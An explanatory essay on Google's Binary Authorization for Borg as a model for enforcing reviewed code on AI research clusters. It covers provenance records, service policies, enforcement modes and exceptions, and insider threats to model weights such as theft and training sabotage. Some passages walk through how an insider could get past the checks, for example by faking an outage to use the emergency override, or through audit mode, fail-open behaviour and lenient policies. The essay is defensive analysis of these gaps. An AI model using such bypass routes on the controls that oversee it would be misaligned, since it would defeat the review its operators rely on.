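# Binary Authorization for Borg as a precedent for enforcing reviewed code on AI research clusters

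## What problem was Binary Authorization for Borg built to solve?

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is a security check that Google runs inside its own data centres. Before a program can start with access to sensitive data, BAB checks that its code and settings were reviewed and that a trusted system built it from that code. Google designed BAB particularly to stop a single employee, or someone using that employee's account, from running their own program to read or alter Google users' data. Google Cloud sells a similarly named product, Binary Authorization, which grew out of the internal system but is distinct from it.

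### Borg, jobs and identities

Engineers at Google normally leave it to Borg, the company's cluster manager, to choose the machines that run their programs. They submit a job, which consists of a program and its configuration and can run on one machine or thousands. Borg finds machines with room to spare, installs the program, starts it, and restarts it if it fails. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes two broad kinds of job: services that should never go down, such as Gmail and web search, and batch jobs, which process data and finish in anything from a few seconds to a few days. Borg inspired Kubernetes, the open-source cluster manager that many other companies use.

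The scale matters because no person could look over what runs on such a system. Google reports hundreds of thousands of jobs, from many thousands of applications, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each. Those figures go back to Verma and colleagues in 2015, and Google's current documents repeat them almost word for word, so they are better read as a floor than as a measurement. A fresher number comes from Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*: Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, for products that include Search, Maps and YouTube. (A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run.)

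A job may run on any suitable machine, so its location is a poor guide to what it should be allowed to do. Google therefore gives each job a service identity, a name that the job can prove cryptographically. Borg issues credentials for that name when it starts the job, and the job presents them with each request to another service or data store. The owner of the data keeps a list of the identities that may read it. Several jobs can share one identity. According to Google's main public paper on BAB, only the employees responsible for running a service can launch or change jobs under the service's name.

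Binary Authorization for Borg replaced the older practice of trusting whatever was already inside Google's network. Lees and Chuvakin trace the system to the limits of that perimeter model, which became clear as Borg grew. One limit is that a firewall does little to stop an insider.

### Why it is not enough to check who launches a job

Suppose a mail service keeps its users' messages in a database that accepts requests only from jobs running under the mail service's identity. An engineer on the team, who is allowed to launch such jobs, writes a short program on her own computer that copies every mailbox it can reach to a place she controls. She submits it as a job under the mail service's identity. Borg confirms that she is entitled to do this and that her team has enough computing quota, then starts the job and issues its credentials. The database accepts the valid identity and returns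 the messages. Every check has worked as designed, but access meant for the mail program is available to anyone who can start a job under the mail service's identity.

The example is invented, but production roles at Google do carry the power it relies on. A production role is an identity under which work can run. In a description of its production controls updated in June 2024, Google writes that a role's members can read, write or delete the data the role owns, and can execute code with the role's authority.

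Google protects some user data with a second check. When a person logs in, a central service issues a short-lived ticket, and a data store can refuse any request without the ticket of the user concerned. This limits what the engineer could steal but doesn't rule out theft, because the program that receives the tickets is itself a job. If she replaced the mail service's front end with a modified version, the tickets of everyone who logged in would pass through her code.

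The same job could reach Borg without the engineer intending any harm. An outsider who had stolen her credentials could submit it, and Borg could not distinguish that submission from one of hers. She could also expose messages by mistake, if she built the real mail program from the copy on her own computer and forgot to remove a debugging line that writes the text of messages to a log half the company can read.

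Google uses the term insider risk for the first two cases, the malicious employee and the outsider with an employee's credentials. The definition excludes honest mistakes, but the system was meant to prevent those too. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's book on building secure systems, gives equal weight to the well-meaning engineer who builds from unreviewed changes and the attacker who deploys a backdoored program from a stolen account. It concludes that a system should verify what someone is deploying as well as who is deploying it, since the person may be mistaken or may mean harm.

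All three cases involve unilateral access, which one person can use without anyone else's approval. Google targets this access rather than malice, which is sensible because a computer can check whether a second person approved a change but not what the first person intended. The reasoning is partly statistical. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) observe that members of a development team know and trust one another, but the chance that someone in the organisation will tamper with code or data rises as the organisation grows.

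Google says that removing all access, including the power to launch jobs, might not be workable because the engineers who keep its services running have to be able to repair them. It distinguishes two main ways staff can access a service. One is administrative access, where a person gives commands directly. A separate set of controls covers this route, for example by requiring a colleague to approve risky commands. The other route is through the software itself, and BAB guards that one. The two protections depend on each other. Stopping the engineer from reading the mail database by hand would achieve little if she could send a program to read it for her.

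### Google's answer

BAB lets the owners of each service set a policy for which code and configuration may run under the service's identity, and changes to the policy also require review. Borg checks each job with BAB before issuing credentials and does not start a job that fails the policy, even if the person submitting it is allowed to launch jobs for that service. By default, Google must be able to trace the program to human-readable source in the official repository, which generally means that a second engineer approved it, and the configuration must have gone through the same process. In the mail example, the engineer would need a colleague to review her copying program before she could run it. When Google announced BAB publicly, it described the change as a move from trust based on job identity, which covers everyone who can run jobs under a given name, to trust based on code identity,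 which covers a particular piece of reviewed code.

### How old the system is, and how much it covers

The best evidence for BAB's age is *Software Supply Chain Integrity*, a short paper that Google submitted to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a software security workshop in June 2021. Brewer wrote in it that BAB had been in use for more than eight years and was mandatory for all of Google's production workloads. Submissions were due by 26 May, so BAB was in use by about the spring of 2013, though it may not have been mandatory then or done everything it does now. Borg is much older. Verma and colleagues, writing in 2015, drew on more than a decade of running it, so Google must have operated Borg for years before BAB existed and then added the check to a system already full of jobs.

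Google did not publish a paper on BAB until December 2019, and the version now online is dated May 2024. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) turned BAB's main ideas into a public standard, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, which other organisations can adopt in stages. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that Google first conceived BAB to guard against insiders, and that it is now also used to show that released software has not been tampered with. Such tampering had become a pressing concern with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which outside attackers planted malicious code in a software company's updates and so reached thousands of its customers.

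In 2021 Google wrote that BAB was mandatory for all production workloads. In June 2024 it wrote that the majority of production workloads run programs and configurations built from peer-reviewed code, and that BAB enforces this. These statements are compatible because, as the May 2024 paper describes, every service on Borg must have a policy, but the policies can vary. A service with no access to sensitive data may have a lenient policy or one that turns BAB off, and in rare cases so may a service with an approved exception. BAB is therefore a precedent for a company-wide rule that is strictest where the data is sensitive, but it doesn't prove that every program at Google passes human review before it runs.

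All of this comes from Google's own account of its system. The documents describe the design in some detail and agree on the essentials, but they don't report how many attacks BAB has stopped.

### From user data to model weights

For a company that develops AI, the closest equivalent to user data is the model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, the American research organisation, called them the crown jewels of an AI organisation in a 2024 report on protecting them, because they embody the company's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. The developer also can't enforce its rules on a stolen copy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that the thief can retrain the model to remove its safety measures, or use it to do AI research for a competitor.

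The weights are most exposed on the research cluster, the machines a developer uses to train models and run experiments rather than to serve customers. Jobs there routinely load weights, change them and write them back. As in the earlier mailbox example, an authorised researcher, or someone with the researcher's credentials, could submit a job that looks like any other experiment but copies the weights out.

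Code on a research cluster can damage models as well as copy data. Delaney and colleagues list several ways an insider could corrupt the training of later models, including poisoning training data and altering training code, and warn that the harm may build up over time and be hard to detect. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that an insider could overwrite selected weights in a finished model to change how it behaves. A sabotaged model may serve customers or help train its successor before anyone notices, a risk with no close counterpart in a leak of user data.

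In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, in its words as reported by Fortune (2024), "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model. It then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's allegation that the intern, a doctoral student unhappy about the allocation of resources, had tampered with code in June and July of that year. These are one party's allegations, and ByteDance also maintained that its official projects and other business were unaffected. Still, BAB was designed for the kind of situation they describe, in which someone with legitimate access and a grievance is able to run altered code on shared machines for weeks.

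Attackers can steal weights by many other routes. RAND's report identifies 38 ways of attacking them, in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the report and lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials as the first two categories. These overlap with BAB's task less than their names suggest, because the examples under unauthorised code are attacks on flaws in software, and reviewed software has flaws too.

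The analogy is weakest where it depends on keeping experiments apart from sensitive data. Google can be strict about jobs that touch user data partly because so much of its other work never needs that data, and it lets development and testing jobs without sensitive data run under fewer controls. On a research cluster, the experiments and the valuable data are much harder to separate, since researchers are often studying the weights themselves. Exempting experiments from review would therefore exempt many of the jobs that can read the weights, but including them would require review of work that researchers may revise many times a day. Google has had this difficulty too. It counts iterative machine learning development among the few cases that are poorly suited to human review before deployment, and relies on other controls there.

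## How does a job prove where its code came from?

Google requires four steps by default to run a program on Borg. A person reviews the code, a verifiable build turns it into a program, the program is packaged in a container image, and the job runs under a service identity. Each step leaves a record, because it is hard to tell where a finished program came from by examining it. The build turns readable source code into machine instructions that people mostly can't read, and Spradlin and colleagues warn that inspecting the result alone may not show whether it is safe.

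### From an edit to a running job

Suppose the mail team from the earlier example needs to fix a fault in message search. An engineer edits the code and sends the change to a colleague. Most of Google's source code sits in one central repository, where a change needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author, and the owners of a system must approve changes to it. The record at this stage is the stored change with its approval. One person can't produce this record alone, but two people working together can, and so can an outsider who has taken over two accounts. A reviewer who approves whatever arrives has much the same effect as one who is colluding with the author.

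Someone who controls the repository needs no approval to change the code. SLSA, the public standard that grew out of BAB, gives the example of attackers who broke into the server that held the PHP programming language's source code and inserted two malicious changes.

Review also doesn't cover the whole program. The mail service probably includes open-source code that outsiders wrote. When Google imports such code, it checks that the import is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but the outside developers' changes often haven't all been through a review equivalent to Google's own.

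Once the fix is in the repository, Google's central build system compiles it in an environment isolated from the employees who request builds. The system writes the provenance, a signed record of the build's inputs and outputs. An attacker needs either the signing key or some control over the build system to forge this record.

The program then goes into a container image. Google does not modify images after they are built, so engineers change a running program by rebuilding the whole image and redeploying it. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, identifies each image. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash should be infeasible. An attacker could swap in another file, but its hash would not match the one in the provenance.

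To run a job, the engineer also submits a configuration, which lists the images to run and the parameters, arguments and flags to start them with. The program's hash doesn't cover these settings, so they need a separate review.

Finally, Borg starts the job under the mail service's identity and gives it a certificate to prove it. To forge the certificate, an attacker would need to control Borg's central controller or another system that Google allows to issue certificates for that identity.

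### What the provenance contains

Google's provenance covers a build's sources and dependencies, the hashes of the files it produced, and the full build parameters. Spradlin and colleagues recommend a more detailed set of fields to anyone building a similar system. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each field might hold for the mail program.

| Field | What it records | Possible entry |
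|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Which system produced the record, and why to trust it | Signature of the central build service |
| Outputs | The hash of each file that the build produced | 4b7e...91c0 |
| Sources | The main code, with its location and exact version | main-repository/mail/server, version 58213 |
| Dependencies | Libraries, compilers and tools that the sources don't fully specify | An encryption library and a compiler, each with its hash |
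| Command | The instruction that started the build | build mail/server |
| Environment | Anything else needed to repeat the build | Processor type |
| Input metadata | Facts about the inputs that a later check may use | Time at which the fix entered the repository |
| Debugging information | Details that help to trace faults but have no bearing on security | Name of the build machine |
| Versioning | The time of the build and the version of the record's format | 3 March, 14:05; format 2 |

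Spradlin and colleagues treat only authenticity and outputs as essential. How much of the other information to include depends on what later checks require. Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, leaves out the build command because it is the same for every package.

A field gives no protection unless somebody checks it. Suppose the mail engineer can't alter the source but can choose any options for the compiler, the tool that turns source into a program. GCC, a widely used compiler, has an option that redefines names in the code as it compiles. With it she could completely change how the program behaves without changing the reviewed source. Checking only the source location would miss this.

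SLSA's provenance format separates the parameters a user supplies from those the build platform sets. Whoever checks the provenance record must examine the user's parameters and should reject any they don't recognise. They can trust the platform's parameters because they already trust the platform to write the record. SLSA also recommends storing compiler options next to the source code, so that checking the source covers the options too.

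The list of dependencies deserves more caution because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at its highest build level. A build may therefore have used dependencies that aren't on the list.

### Why the signing key must stay outside the build

To compile a program, a build system has to run instructions that its users wrote. The mail team's build file might call a script that generates a table of time zones before compilation starts. The central service runs that script, though anyone on the team could have written it. Most build services allow such steps because a large organisation needs many kinds of build. Spradlin and colleagues call the feature remote code execution "by design", after the serious type of security flaw that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's computer.

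If the build script could reach the signing key, it could copy the key, and its author could then sign any provenance she liked. Even without copying the key, the script might insert false information into the provenance, leave something on the machine that alters the next build, or tamper with another team's build running at the same time.

The remedy is to run the team's commands in one environment and sign the provenance in another. A trusted program, the orchestrator, prepares a clean environment, starts the build there, and creates and signs the provenance when the build finishes. The team's commands run in a sandbox or on a separate machine, with no access to the signing key or any other special privilege.

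Spradlin and colleagues recommend a stricter design in which the team must also declare all inputs in advance and only the orchestrator may fetch them. Otherwise the script could download a library during the build, and the library might not appear in the provenance. Google says it designed its own build system to stop builds from influencing one another or compromising the provenance.

An attack in May 2026 showed what can happen without this separation. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of open-source programming libraries. The files carried valid provenance because the attackers had got their own code into the project's automated release process, where it took the credential that the build used to prove its identity. They then published and signed their packages with that credential. The signed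 records correctly named the repository, build service and release procedure.

The packages' provenance came from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, whose system reaches SLSA Build Level 2. The maintainers corrected several reports that the packages met Level 3, the highest build level. At Level 2, a hosted service signs the record but need not isolate builds from one another or from the signing credential. Level 3 requires both kinds of isolation, and the maintainers conclude that a platform with them would have prevented this attack. According to SLSA's *Build* requirements, forging Level 2 provenance takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy, while forging Level 3 provenance takes a vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit.

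Isolation doesn't protect against the people who run the build system. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification states that Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform. The SolarWinds attackers gained equivalent access from outside by compromising the company's build platform and installing a program that added malicious behaviour during each build. This gap matters for BAB because Google built it mainly to protect against insiders. Google's paper on the system says only that strict automated requirements and additional manual controls govern the components that enforce BAB.

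### Three reasons to believe a build

Google accepts a program's provenance record because its own build service produced it. The service signs each record with a key that only it can use, so the check at deployment only has to read the signed record. Google builds each program once and doesn't need a second build to produce exactly the same file. However, every service then depends on this one build system to produce truthful records. SLSA argues that this trade-off saves labour, because engineers only have to do the slow manual work of hardening a few build platforms, and computers can then check any number of programs automatically.

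An organisation that didn't want to trust the original build could repeat it. For the mail program, the checker would fetch the exact source version named in the provenance, run the recorded command, and compare the new file with the submitted one bit by bit. This is hard to do at scale because builds often take minutes or hours, while deployment decisions often have to be made within milliseconds. The build must also be reproducible, meaning that it produces an identical file every time. A program that stores the time of its own compilation, for instance, would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it.

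Some open-source projects, such as Debian, can't or don't want to rely on a central authority, so they can use a quorum of rebuilders instead. Each rebuilder watches for new packages, builds them in advance on its own machines and publishes the results. The checker looks up the program's hash in several of these databases and accepts the program if enough rebuilders agree. Building in advance avoids the delay at deployment, but the builds must still be reproducible. A quorum would have helped against the TanStack attack, because the attackers had contaminated files that the project's own builds shared. A rebuilder working from the same source on separate machines would have produced a different, clean package.

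Newer designs try to make a single build service easier to trust. *Kettle* (2026) describes a design that keeps the signing key inside the processor's security hardware, where neither the build's commands nor the machine's operators can reach it.

All of these methods establish which source code a program came from, but not whether that code is harmless. If the mail repository contains a malicious change, a trusted service will compile it faithfully and any number of rebuilders will agree on the result. Google's choice looks sensible for a company with one repository and one build system. Rebuilders inside the same company would probably share administrators with the original service, adding less independence than Debian gets from outside rebuilders.

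### Checking the record

When a job arrives, the policy engine, which is the program that decides whether the job may run, has to make three checks:

1. The provenance is authentic.
2. The provenance belongs to this particular program.
3. The contents of the provenance satisfy the policy.

Spradlin and colleagues illustrate the checks with a small signed record that has only two fields. A version for the mail program would look like this:

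```
{
  "sub": "sha-256; 4b7e...91c0",
  "input": {"source_uri": "main-repository/mail/server"}
}
```

The field "sub", short for subject, holds the program's hash, and "source_uri" holds the location of its source. Suppose the only rule in the mail service's policy is that the program must come from main-repository/mail/server.

The repaired mail program passes. The engine verifies the signature, which confirms that the build service signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The engine then calculates the hash of the submitted program, gets 4b7e...91c0, and finds the same value in the record. Lastly, it confirms that the source location in the record matches the one in the policy.

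Suppose the engineer who wants to copy every mailbox writes her program in her own folder, main-repository/users/copier, and asks the central service to build it. The service builds it and gives her genuine provenance, with a valid signature and a hash that matches her program. The job still fails, because the provenance lists users/copier as the source location and the policy requires mail/server.

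Suppose an engineer tries to pass off her own file as the mail server. If she edits the file's record to show the right source location, the signature no longer matches. If she signs the edited record herself, the engine doesn't accept her key. If she attaches the mail server's genuine record to her file, the hash is wrong. To run her code, she would have to put it in the mail server's source, where a colleague must approve it.

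A company could use a simpler scheme in which the build system signs only approved programs and the cluster runs anything with a valid signature. This performs all three checks at once, but it hides the reasons for approval in the build system's settings. To guarantee that each service runs only code from its own repository, the company would need a separate key for every repository and would have to trust the build system to choose the right one each time. With provenance, the build service can sign everything with a single key, and each service's policy explicitly lists the source it accepts. SLSA argues for making this explicit because settings meant to leave only one path from source to release are almost impossible to get right and keep right.

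The engine also needs a reliable way to find each program's record. Spradlin and colleagues advise sending the record with the program, after Google had trouble with a separate database.

### What each service's policy requires

Google calls the rules for a given identity the service-specific policy. The default version has three requirements: auditable code, submitted code and submitted configuration.

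Code is auditable if its provenance can be traced from the container image back to human-readable source. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the official repository. Auditability alone wouldn't stop the engineer's copying program, since the central service built it and recorded where it came from, but investigators could later read the source to see what the program did. For some services without sensitive data, Google accepts a policy that requires only auditability.

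Submitted code must come from a specified location in the official repository. This indirectly involves a second person, because Google says that submission "generally implies" review. That wording suggests that the check relies largely on the repository to have rejected unreviewed changes. If a policy accepted code from a part of the repository that didn't require review, the job could pass without anyone but the author having seen the code.

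Google requires configuration, including command-line flags, to go through the same review and submission as the code. Suppose the mail program has a legitimate flag that sets where it sends its nightly backup. Without this review, the engineer could run the reviewed program unchanged, with the flag pointing to a server she controls. The program would send her every mailbox, even though its provenance was authentic, its hash matched and its source location was right.

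Honest mistakes in configuration can do comparable damage. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of accidentally connecting a live service to a test version of its backend. They also observe that engineers tend to be less careful with configuration than with code. Engineers who would never release a program built from their own modified copy of the code may change its configuration without saving the change to the repository or getting it reviewed. Reviewing configuration files solves only part of the problem, because not every setting can be managed like code.

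Teams can add their own rules. Google (2019) mentions a check that a program was built from tested code, and Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring a recent version or a recent scan for known vulnerabilities. An old version of the mail program may have passed review years ago but still contain a flaw that attackers have since learned to use. Lees and Chuvakin add that it helps to combine rules that depend on different systems, because an attacker who takes over the vulnerability scanner, for example, still has to satisfy the rule about where the program was built.

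Anyone blocked by the policy has a reason to change it. If the engineer could edit it alone, she could add users/copier to the list of accepted sources, run her program and then restore the original. Google prevents this by requiring review of policy changes, but two people on the same team could still agree to weaken their own rules, out of malice or impatience. It would help to check automatically that every team's policy meets criteria set for the whole organisation, as Spradlin and colleagues suggest.

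Google attaches each policy to an identity and applies it when a job starts rather than when the program is built, because at build time it is hard to know where a program will run or what data it will access. For example, the same mail program might run under a test identity with fake messages and a lenient policy, and later under the production identity with real messages and the full set of requirements.

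### How a failed check cuts off the data

These checks would achieve little if a program could reach the data without passing them. Spradlin and colleagues use the term choke point for a place through which every request to deploy software must pass. Google put its check in Borg's central controller, which it now calls Borg Prime and called the Borgmaster in older papers. The controller starts jobs and issues the certificates they need to communicate with other services.

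When the mail team submits its repaired program, the controller confirms that the submitter may run jobs as the mail service. It then checks with BAB whether the job meets the policy. If the job passes, the controller issues a certificate and a matching private key and starts the job. A job that fails gets neither, unless the service is in audit mode or someone has invoked the emergency override.

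According to Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), the controller sends the job's certificate and key to the chosen machine over an encrypted connection on which each side has proved its identity. The machine needs its own credentials for this, and Google's 2024 description of BeyondProd, the company's wider security design, says the machine can decrypt them only after its startup software passes a check. If someone has tampered with that software, the machine therefore can't receive the mail service's identity.

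When a program connects to the mail database, the database checks that the program's certificate is valid, that Google hasn't revoked it, and that the identity on it belongs to a permitted caller. The database may also ask for the ticket of the user whose messages the program is requesting. It doesn't need to check the program's source or provenance because, according to Google, a valid certificate already implies that the caller runs on a trusted machine and has passed BAB's checks.

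Suppose the engineer starts her copying program on a production machine without the controller's approval. The program runs, but it has no certificate for the mail service, so the database refuses its requests. Making a certificate herself wouldn't help. In a similar case that Google describes, an employee creates a certificate in the name of a powerful network administrator. The service she contacts rejects the connection because the employee isn't on the list of who may issue certificates for which identities. A certificate for the test version of the mail service would also fail if the team follows Google's example and configures production services not to trust test identities.

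Merely refusing to start a container gives weaker protection. Kubernetes can check containers in the central server that receives requests to run them, but its documentation describes several ways to bypass that server for someone with enough access to a machine or to the cluster's internal records. In one, the software that manages an individual machine starts a container from a local file. If that container fails the central check, it still runs, and the server never registers it.

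Kubernetes limits the harm a stray container started this way can do by preventing it from loading the secrets that the cluster stores. The container may still be able to read files on the machine, and it could query any database that accepts queries from every program inside the network. At Google, each data store that requires a certificate would still separately reject a program that got past the controller.

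That second barrier protects only data behind such a service, not a file that any program on the machine can open. A certificate is also only as meaningful as the policy for the identity it names, and services with lenient policies receive certificates too. Google also lets a service's owners restrict its data to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements. For the most sensitive data, this is safer than listing permitted identities, because such a list is only as strict as the weakest policy among them.

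## What happens to a job that breaks the rule?

Borg withholds the certificate from a job that fails BAB's check only if the service enforces its policy. The policy sets what code and configuration a job must have, and a separate enforcement mode sets what Borg does with a job that violates the policy. One team might have a strict policy but only log violations, while another has a lenient policy that Borg always enforces. Unreviewed code could run under either team's identity, but only the first team's log would show a violation.

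### One job under four settings

Suppose the engineer submits her copying program from the earlier example under the mail service's identity. The program breaks the default policy because the central build service built it from her own folder and no colleague reviewed it.

| Setting | What Borg blocks | What goes on record | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy, deploy-time enforcement | The job, which gets no certificate | The request and the failed check | The engineer, through an error message, and the service's owners |
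| Default policy, audit mode | Nothing | The violation, with the code and configuration | The service's owners |
| Default policy, continuous verification of a job that has already started | Nothing | The violation of the current policy | The service's owners, within about a day |
| Policy that requires only auditable code | Nothing | The code and configuration, with no violation | Nobody |

Google's current paper on BAB describes enforcement, continuous verification and policies that require only that code be auditable. The entries for audit mode and for logging refused jobs follow the advice of Spradlin and colleagues, who call audit mode a dry run. The information about alerts to owners at deployment comes from Google (2020), a white paper on privileged access, which states that BAB alerts a service's owners when a job doesn't meet the requirements.

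Under enforcement, Borg refuses the job, which keeps the mailboxes safe. The main practical problem is then the error message, because an honest engineer who can't tell why her job was refused may start looking for a way around the check. Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend stating the fault in the message and suggesting a remedy, such as rebuilding from the accepted source or changing the policy. Google's early system often couldn't do this. It looked up provenance by a file's hash, and when many builds had produced the same file, the most it could report was "None of these 497,129 records met the policy." Google also replaced an early policy language with a very limited one, because the first was too flexible to allow clear error messages.

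In audit mode, the check reaches the same result, but Borg starts the job anyway and issues its certificate. The mail database can't distinguish this certificate from any other, so the engineer may have the contents of every mailbox before anyone reads the alert. Audit mode works better against honest mistakes. If she had accidentally left a debugging line in the mail program, her team could remove it after seeing the alert.

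Continuous verification runs alongside whichever mode applies at deployment. At least once a day, a BAB process compares the jobs that Borg has started with their current policies and notifies the owners of any that don't comply. Google leaves it to the owners to reduce the risk and doesn't mention stopping the job automatically, perhaps because stopping a job that serves mail could cause an outage. A program might copy the mailboxes in an hour, possibly long before the next check. The notice also goes to the engineer's own team, and she could be the one who reads it.

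The copying program complies with a policy that requires only auditable code. Its source stays on file, but BAB has no violation to report, so investigators would need some other reason to look. The policy would still stop a version she compiled on her laptop, since no trusted record would connect that program to its source.

### From three modes to two

Google's current paper lists two enforcement modes, deploy-time enforcement and continuous validation, which it also calls continuous verification. An earlier version apparently included a third, deploy-time audit. Long (2021), in *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google*, reports that Google specified deploy-time audit, deploy-time enforcement and continuous verification, in order of increasing security.

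Long was writing for Kosli, which sells compliance software, and his post promotes its product. He is still probably reliable on this point, because a long passage about compliance that he quotes from Google reappears almost word for word in the current paper. Google's December 2019 announcement of the original paper is less helpful. It mentions an enforcement service and an audit trail, but an audit trail records what ran and can exist under any mode.

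Lees and Chuvakin also give evidence that Google used audit mode. They write that Google began with a dry run and still uses one briefly for new projects before enforcing those projects' policies, though their article switches freely between discussing BAB and the product that Google Cloud sells.

Audit mode seems to continue in practice, though it is no longer on the list. Google now says that services can opt out of deploy-time enforcement in rare cases, and that continuous verification applies to every job regardless of its mode at deployment. If a service opts out, Borg starts its non-compliant jobs and BAB reports them later, which amounts to audit mode with a delay of up to a day. Google hasn't explained the change in wording. Most likely, letting violations through was once an ordinary stage on the way to enforcement and is now an exception that a team must justify.

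### The emergency override

Suppose a faulty release stops the mail service at three in the morning. The engineer on call has a fix, but no colleague is awake to review it and the normal release process would take an hour. Google puts restoring the service first, even if that means running code that hasn't been reviewed or verifiably built. The engineer resubmits the job with an emergency flag and a written justification, and Borg starts it despite the policy. Engineers can also use the flag when BAB malfunctions and blocks jobs that should pass.

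BAB then logs the job's details, including the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. It notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity. Continuous verification also looks for jobs that started this way, so a temporary fix shouldn't become permanent unnoticed.

A developer has to submit a justification for an override, but apparently nobody has to approve it before the job starts, since Google's paper on BAB doesn't mention any such approval. Google is stricter with what it calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities and access across the company. In a June 2026 description of its production controls, Google writes that these services allow no unilateral access even in an emergency, except when staff have locked themselves out. An override on a foundational service should therefore need a second person,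 although Google doesn't describe how that approval works.

For an ordinary service, the engineer who wants the mailboxes could invent an outage and use the flag to start her copying program. The security team would receive a notice with her excuse and a reference to her code. This should deter most employees, who can expect to be identified. It is a weaker deterrent to an outsider with a stolen account, who may need only a few minutes and whose actions would be logged under the account owner's name. Spradlin and colleagues list the override as a way for an attacker to get past the deployment check. They recommend sufficient logging and auditing, which can shorten an attack or expose it afterwards but can't prevent it.

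Even with the snapshot, an investigator may have no proof that the program came from the source code they are reading, unless it was built verifiably. Google doesn't specify whether the snapshot contains the source, the compiled program or both.

Spradlin and colleagues advise that every override should trigger an alarm and a prompt audit, and that overrides should be rare enough to make this practical. If there are too many, auditors may be unable to tell an attack from routine use. Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, so if even one launch in a million used an override, auditors would have about 4,000 launches to account for each week, although a single override could cover many of them.

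Google hasn't published how often its engineers override BAB, but it does describe how it keeps a similar kind of emergency access rare. Engineers who need to act directly under one of the most sensitive production identities request temporary access. Another authorised person must approve the request, and the access usually lasts less than a day. Google manually audits each grant afterwards and uses the findings to improve its tools so that engineers won't need the same access again. The same approach would suit BAB, since a team that repeatedly overrides the check probably needs a faster way to release reviewed code.

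### Exceptions that last

An override applies to one job. Google also allows exceptions that cover a whole service, and it says less about who approves them.

A team can opt its service out of deploy-time enforcement. BAB still checks the service's jobs against its policy, but Borg no longer refuses jobs that fail the check. Google allows this only in rare cases and requires an adequate justification. It doesn't say who decides whether a justification is adequate, or whether the opt-out expires.

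A team whose service has no access to sensitive data can instead adopt a more permissive policy. A second engineer has to review the policy, but Google doesn't say whether that person must come from outside the team, or who confirms that the service has no access to sensitive data. That access may also change. A tool that draws charts from public statistics this year could gain access to user records next year, and the permissive policy would then no longer be appropriate.

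Google has a partial safeguard against this. BAB tracks how well systems conform to its requirements, and Google publishes the results internally. The owners of the user records can look up the charting tool's results before they grant it access. This helps only if they check, and check again when the tool's policy changes.

The most lenient policy turns BAB off. This goes further than opting out of enforcement, because it leaves continuous verification with no requirements to apply. Google describes BAB's audit trail as covering jobs that have BAB enabled, so a job under this policy presumably leaves none. If the mail service had BAB switched off, the copying program would start, and BAB would neither record nor report it.

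The mail service handles sensitive data, so it would need one of Google's rare approved exceptions to have such a policy. The paper doesn't identify who approves these exceptions.

In the June 2026 version of its description of its production controls, Google says that managed exceptions with valid business justifications are kept in a risk register, a list of risks that an organisation has knowingly accepted. The June 2024 version doesn't include this statement. The register covers exceptions to both BAB and Google's strictest controls on administrative access, and Google doesn't give the number of either. Still, a central register should make it harder for a team to forget an exception it obtained years ago.

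### Why enforcement doesn't end the checking

Even if Google allowed no exceptions, it would need to check jobs after they start, because policies change. Suppose the mail team learns of a serious flaw in an old version of its server and changes the policy to exclude that version. A copy that Borg started six weeks ago passed the earlier policy, and without a later check it could keep running until somebody happened to replace it. The problem is greatest when a service gets its first policy, since every job already running started without one. Before adopting a policy, the team can also use records of existing jobs to see which ones would fail it.

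The checking service can also break down. Google's target was for each check to take no more than 100 milliseconds. If BAB doesn't respond, Borg can either start the job unchecked (failing open) or refuse to start it (failing closed). Spradlin and colleagues write that failing open is often necessary to keep services available, especially when an organisation first introduces enforcement. However, an attacker who can disable the checking service can then run unreviewed code. Later verification can at least find the jobs that Borg started unchecked.

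BAB now appears to fail closed in at least some cases, since Google's current paper describes the emergency override as a backup for a BAB failure that "would otherwise block a deployment". Failing closed is safer because an engineer has to decide to bypass the check and give a reason. It also makes the override harder to remove, because without it Google would have no way to start a repair job while BAB was down.

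A later check depends on complete logs. Google found that recording each job request wasn't enough, because a request on Borg refers to program packages and reserved machine resources whose details are stored elsewhere. Its engineers had to combine three sets of logs to recover everything a policy decision required. An organisation that discovers such a gap after an incident can't recover the missing information.

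Somebody independent also has to read the results. In its 2020 white paper, Google describes a central security team that monitors exceptions in the deployment logs to ensure that unreviewed code doesn't run in privileged environments, whether by accident or through an attack. When Google detects a violation of its access policies, security staff from outside the core engineering and operations teams investigate whether it was deliberate, a mistake or the work of someone with stolen credentials. If they suspect malice, they escalate the case and may collect more evidence, such as records of what data the person accessed. Independence matters in the mail example because the daily notice could go straight to the engineer who started the copying program.

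### How much of Borg the rule covers

Google says in its current paper on BAB that the system applies to all services running on Borg, but in its June 2026 description of production controls it says that some workloads must always run without BAB. Both can be true because every service must have a policy, and the policy may turn BAB off. This is also why Google still says only that the majority of production workloads run peer-reviewed code.

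Google counts development experiments with no access to sensitive data as production, along with the systems that control employees' access. The workloads outside the majority may therefore be mostly experiments rather than services that handle users' messages, though Google doesn't give a breakdown.

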